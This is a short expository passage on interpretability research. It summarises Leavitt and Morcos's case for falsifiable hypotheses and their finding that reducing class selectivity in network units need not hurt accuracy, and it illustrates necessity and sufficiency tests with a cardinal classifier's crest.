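Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos proposed a more general remedy in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that the field relies too much on intuition, with researchers accepting a convincing heat map or a unit that responds to cats as an explanation without asking what result would prove it wrong. They consider intuition a good source of hypotheses, but say each hypothesis needs to be specific enough for an experiment to refute it.

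Many researchers had assumed that units which respond mainly to one class are important for classification. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by training networks with a penalty on this selectivity. Moderate reductions in selectivity did not lower accuracy, and in some networks accuracy rose. The selective units were easy to interpret, but the networks did not need them to be so selective.

A precise claim also determines which test to use. "The network looks at the crest" is too vague to refute. Keeping only the crest tests whether it is enough for the label, and removing it tests whether the network needs it. The cardinal classifier does not need the crest, because a visible beak can replace it.
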